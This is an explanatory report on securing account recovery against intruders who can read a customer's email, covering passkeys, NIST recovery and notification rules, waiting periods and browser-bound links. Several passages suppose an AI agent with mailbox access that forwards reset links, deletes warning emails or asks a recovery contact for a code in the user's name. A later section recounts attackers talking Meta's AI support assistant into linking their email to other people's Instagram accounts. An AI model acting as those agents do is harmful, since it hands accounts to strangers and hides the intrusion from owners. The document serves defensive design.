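A service can keep out someone who reads a customer's email by requiring at least one proof of identity that doesn't arrive by email, both at login and during account recovery. This protects the account whether the reset link leaked through an agent, a stolen token or a malicious connector. But customers can lose such proofs, and the service then needs another way to confirm who they are.

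### Passkeys with an email fallback

If a service accepts email in place of a passkey or authenticator app, someone who can read the mailbox can still get into the account. A service that introduces passkeys therefore has to change its recovery process as well.

Passkeys are already common. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind the passkey standard, estimated in May that 5 billion were in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had a passkey on at least one account and 49% used passkeys regularly where they could. The group promotes passkeys and surveyed people online, so the survey percentages may be too high for the whole population. In a separate FIDO Alliance index, based on data from companies such as Amazon, Google and PayPal, on average 93% of the companies' accounts could have a passkey and 36% did.

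Most websites are further behind. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* found passkey support at 9,397 of the 100,000 most popular sites, though it couldn't examine about a fifth of them. Support was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% among those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. These figures overstate direct support, because they include sites where customers can use a passkey only through a button such as "Sign in with Google". Most of the sites that had adopted passkeys offered them alongside passwords.

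None of these figures measures how many accounts are protected from someone who can read the owner's email. A person with one passkey counts towards the 75% even if every service they use would still email them a reset link.

Services need an email fallback less now that passkeys can move between devices. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2024) that Apple and Google back up passkeys in encrypted cloud storage. A customer who loses a phone can restore them on a new one by logging in to the cloud account and then entering a further secret, such as the old phone's passcode. A Gmail token provides neither the login nor the secret. A service could therefore stop offering email recovery to customers with synced passkeys while locking out fewer of them than it would have a few years ago.

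### Recovery with two independent proofs

For the recovery of an account with two-factor login, NIST requires one of these:

- Two recovery codes obtained by different methods. The three methods are a code the user saved earlier, a code the service sends to an address on file, and a code it sends to a recovery contact, who is someone the user trusts.
- One recovery code of any of these kinds, plus a login with a single authenticator that still works, such as a password.
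- A repeat of the identity check, if the service has already checked the user's identity.

An agent that can read the mailbox can get an emailed code but still needs something else. A second code sent to the user's phone wouldn't count as that second requirement, because the service would have obtained both codes by the same method.

The rule fails if the second proof is in the mailbox too. NIST intends users to keep saved codes offline, for instance on paper, but some will email them to themselves. A recovery contact may also email their code to the user, and an agent that can send mail could ask the contact for it in the user's name.

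Amft and colleagues found a similar failure when they asked websites to remove a lost second factor. Two business sites required the account's owner to approve the request. The researchers were the only users, so the approval request went to the same inbox, and they approved it themselves.

The standard also limits how long a code sent to an address on file may stay valid:

| Where the service sends the code | Maximum validity |
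|---|---|
| Phone, by text message or voice call | 10 minutes |
| Email address | 24 hours |
| Postal address in the contiguous United States | 21 days |
| Postal address elsewhere | 30 days |

Codes for recovery contacts may last 24 hours longer, to give the contact time to pass them on.

Services must let users register at least two recovery addresses, but the person recovering the account chooses which one receives the code. Adding a phone number therefore helps an owner who has lost access to their email, but it doesn't stop someone who can read the owner's mailbox, because they will choose email.

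If a user has forgotten a password but still has another authenticator, such as a passkey, NIST's standard treats setting a new password as adding an authenticator, not as account recovery. The user therefore has to log in first. An emailed link isn't enough, because the standard doesn't accept email as a way to log in.

### Notices that go outside the mailbox

NIST requires the service to notify the user after every account recovery. The service must support at least two notification addresses per account, which can be email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses or a phone app that receives push notifications. It must send the notice to all of them except postal addresses, and explain what to do if the user didn't request the recovery.

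The service must also send a letter if the only other notification address is the one that received the recovery code. Without this rule, an intruder who used an emailed code could delete the only notice. The service must also send a letter if the account has no other kind of notification address, or if the user recovers an account with the highest level of login security.

NIST requires services to support two addresses but only recommends that they encourage users to provide more than one. A hobby forum that has only a member's email address can't send a letter, so its notice goes to the mailbox the intruder is reading. A letter also arrives days after the reset, and by then the intruder may have placed orders or copied private messages.

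In *Account Recovery (v3)*, a guide for people who design login systems, Saxe (2021) recommends notifying users through every channel they have agreed to. If someone changes the email address or phone number on an account, the service should also notify the old one. Rao and Sonkeri found that the services they tested favoured email for alerts. For a shop with its own phone app, push notifications would be an easy improvement, because an agent with only a Gmail token can't delete them.

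### When to ask for the second factor

A service can ask for the app code before it accepts a new password, or only when the user next logs in. Either way, a mailbox reader without the code can't get into the account. But if the service asks only at login, the mailbox reader can still change the password and lock the owner out until the owner resets it. Rao and Sonkeri call this a temporary lockout attack, and advise services to check both factors before anyone can change the password.

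Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) tested LinkedIn's recovery process in early 2023 for *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*. After the user entered an emailed code, LinkedIn also asked for a code from the authenticator app if the user had set one up.

The check is only as strong as the process for customers who say they have lost the app. A strict written policy isn't enough, because support staff may not follow it. Amft and colleagues regained access to nine accounts at websites that had warned that losing the second factor would mean losing the account.

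### Waiting periods

A service can delay recovery for a few days to give the owner time to object. Three of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested removed the second factor after a wait of 3 to 14 days, during which they sent several warnings, all to the account's email address. Someone who could only read the mailbox would succeed only if the owner missed these warnings. An agent that can also archive or delete mail could hide each one as it arrived, which would make the delay useless.

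Blessing and colleagues point out that a waiting period depends on the owner paying attention, and they cite research showing that people often fail to recognise or respond to notices about login attempts. An owner who is travelling or in hospital may not see the warnings at all.

Apple's recovery process uses more than messages. It lets a user name a friend who can help, and Blessing and colleagues report that it appears to impose a delay before the user regains access. Apple tells users not to use their devices during the delay, because use would suggest that the request isn't genuine. An owner who keeps using their phone can therefore reveal a false request without reading any email.

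A shop could similarly cancel a recovery if the owner opens the account from a device that is still logged in. This would work best for accounts that people use often. A customer who opens the shop's site exactly once every 30 days has a 10% chance of visiting during a three-day wait that starts at a random time, and a 47% chance during a 14-day wait.

Google used a 48-hour wait in one of the cases that Büttner and colleagues tested between October 2021 and March 2022. The user had a phone number as a second factor but couldn't open the mailbox. If they asked for a reset from a familiar browser, they could confirm a code sent to the phone and register a new email address. Google notified the owner during the wait and sent a reset email to the new address after 48 hours. This option wasn't available from an unfamiliar browser. The wait partly made up for the user's lack of access to the mailbox,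 but they still needed the phone, which someone who could only read the mailbox wouldn't have.

### Checks on the device and the browser

Services can also make recovery harder from an unfamiliar device or location. In early 2023, Büttner and colleagues compared recovery from an account's usual browser with recovery through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. Dropbox and the games shop GOG required the same steps both times. LinkedIn added a CAPTCHA, which the researchers had to solve up to five times. A CAPTCHA can slow automated attacks, but a person who has the emailed code can solve it and continue.

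Google asked for an old password when the browser was unfamiliar, but users could skip the question. Questions about the account are also a weak check because the mailbox may contain the answers. Amft and colleagues note, for example, that someone could find the date an account was created in the owner's inbox.

A service can also make an emailed link work only in the browser that requested it. The service puts a random value in a cookie in that browser and records the value with the link. When someone opens the link, the service checks that the browser sends the same value. Saxe recommends this kind of check as a defence against phishing.

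Tying a link to the browser that requested it protects a login that the owner started, but not a password reset that an outsider started. If the owner requests a sign-in link on their laptop and an agent forwards it to an outsider, the link fails because the outsider's browser doesn't have the required cookie. If the outsider requests a password reset instead, the service puts the cookie in the outsider's browser, so the link works there when the agent forwards it. Emailed codes have the same limitation, because an outsider who started the login already has the page open for entering the code.

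To stop a reset that an attacker started, the service has to check whether the owner has used the browser before, not just whether that browser requested the link. The table compares the two checks.

| Situation | Only the requesting browser can use the link | Only a browser the owner has used before can use the link |
|---|---|---|
| The owner requests a link and an outsider opens a copy | Fails | Fails |
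| An outsider requests a link and opens it | Works | Fails |
| An agent requests and opens a link in the owner's browser | Works | Works |
| The owner requests a link on a laptop and opens it on a phone | Fails | Works if the owner has used the phone for this account |
| The owner requests and opens a link on a new device, having lost the old one | Works | Fails |

Neither check stops an agent that works in the owner's browser. The stricter check also shuts out owners who have lost their only device, who are among the people most likely to need to recover an account. A service could ask them for another form of proof instead.

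### How strangers received Instagram reset links

Account recovery can also fail without anyone reading the owner's mail. In spring 2026, Instagram sent reset links for thousands of accounts to people who didn't own them.

Meta, which owns Instagram, had an AI support assistant for locked-out users. On 1 June, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking the assistant into resetting other people's passwords had spread on Telegram. That weekend, intruders had briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers had asked the chatbot to link their own email address to the target's account, and then reset the password.

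Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blames a bug instead. According to the letter, the AI tool "functioned as intended", but separate code failed to check whether the address supplied by the user belonged to the account. These explanations are compatible, since the attackers could have made the request through the chatbot while the software behind it failed to reject the address. Before sending any link, a service should use ordinary software to compare the address with the one on file, rather than rely on a language model to refuse such requests. Meta promised to fix this check before bringing the tool back.

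The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The total is probably an upper limit. Meta describes its Nebraska figure as an upper limit because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the accounts' real owners.

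The attackers could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor login. This is strong practical evidence for still requiring the second factor after a password reset, although Meta doesn't say how many break-ins the second factor prevented. Restricting an agent's access to the owner's mailbox would have made no difference, because the reset links went to the attackers' email addresses.

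On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had issued. It also required users of the affected accounts to prove their identity again before logging in.

### The case for keeping email recovery

Services have good reasons to keep email recovery. People need it often. Rao and Sonkeri report that four out of five users had forgotten at least one password or other credential in the previous 90 days. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 47% of consumers said they were likely to abandon a purchase or login if they couldn't remember their password, so a shop that makes recovery difficult can expect to lose sales.

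The alternatives also lock out genuine customers. Amft and colleagues permanently lost 30 of their 71 test accounts when they claimed to have lost their second factor, even though they still had their passwords and email. In ten cases the website refused to make an exception. In six they couldn't reach support, sometimes because it was only for paying customers. One site had removed its contact details because it received too many requests. Most of the other sites asked for identity documents, which someone whose bag was stolen may have lost along with their phone.

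Backup codes and recovery keys help only people who keep them. Amft and colleagues received backup codes from 39 sites, six of which tried to check that the user had stored them. Blessing and colleagues describe how someone might write down a recovery key, find the paper months later and throw it away because they no longer know what it is for.

*A Systematic Study of the Consistency of Two-Factor Authentication User Journeys* (2022) concludes that, for the time being, the harm from lockouts seems to outweigh the risk of a weak recovery option. That was a reasonable judgement in 2022, but it is less certain now that many people let AI agents read their mail.

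People with only one device have the most to lose if services stop sending reset links and login codes by email. For *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users in January 2023. They found that 10 of the Google users and 17 of the Apple users could be locked out by losing a single device or other means of access. For 26 of these 27 people, that was their phone. The samples are small, but they suggest that phone-based recovery would fail a substantial minority of people if they lost their phone.

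Email recovery doesn't fully solve this problem, because the user must still be able to open the mailbox. If the ten Google users relied on Gmail for their other accounts, losing the phone could also cut them off from those accounts' reset links. Such users need a second way into the mailbox, whatever other services do.

The proof a service requires for a password reset should depend on what an intruder could do with the account. For a forum account with no payment details, a reset by email alone is sensible, since a lockout would usually do more harm than a break-in. A bank, or a shop that stores a customer's card, should ask for another proof of identity as well.

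A shop could also let customers switch off email recovery themselves if they have registered two passkeys on separate devices, after warning them what would happen if they lost both. NIST requires services to let users register several authenticators and advises services to encourage at least two.
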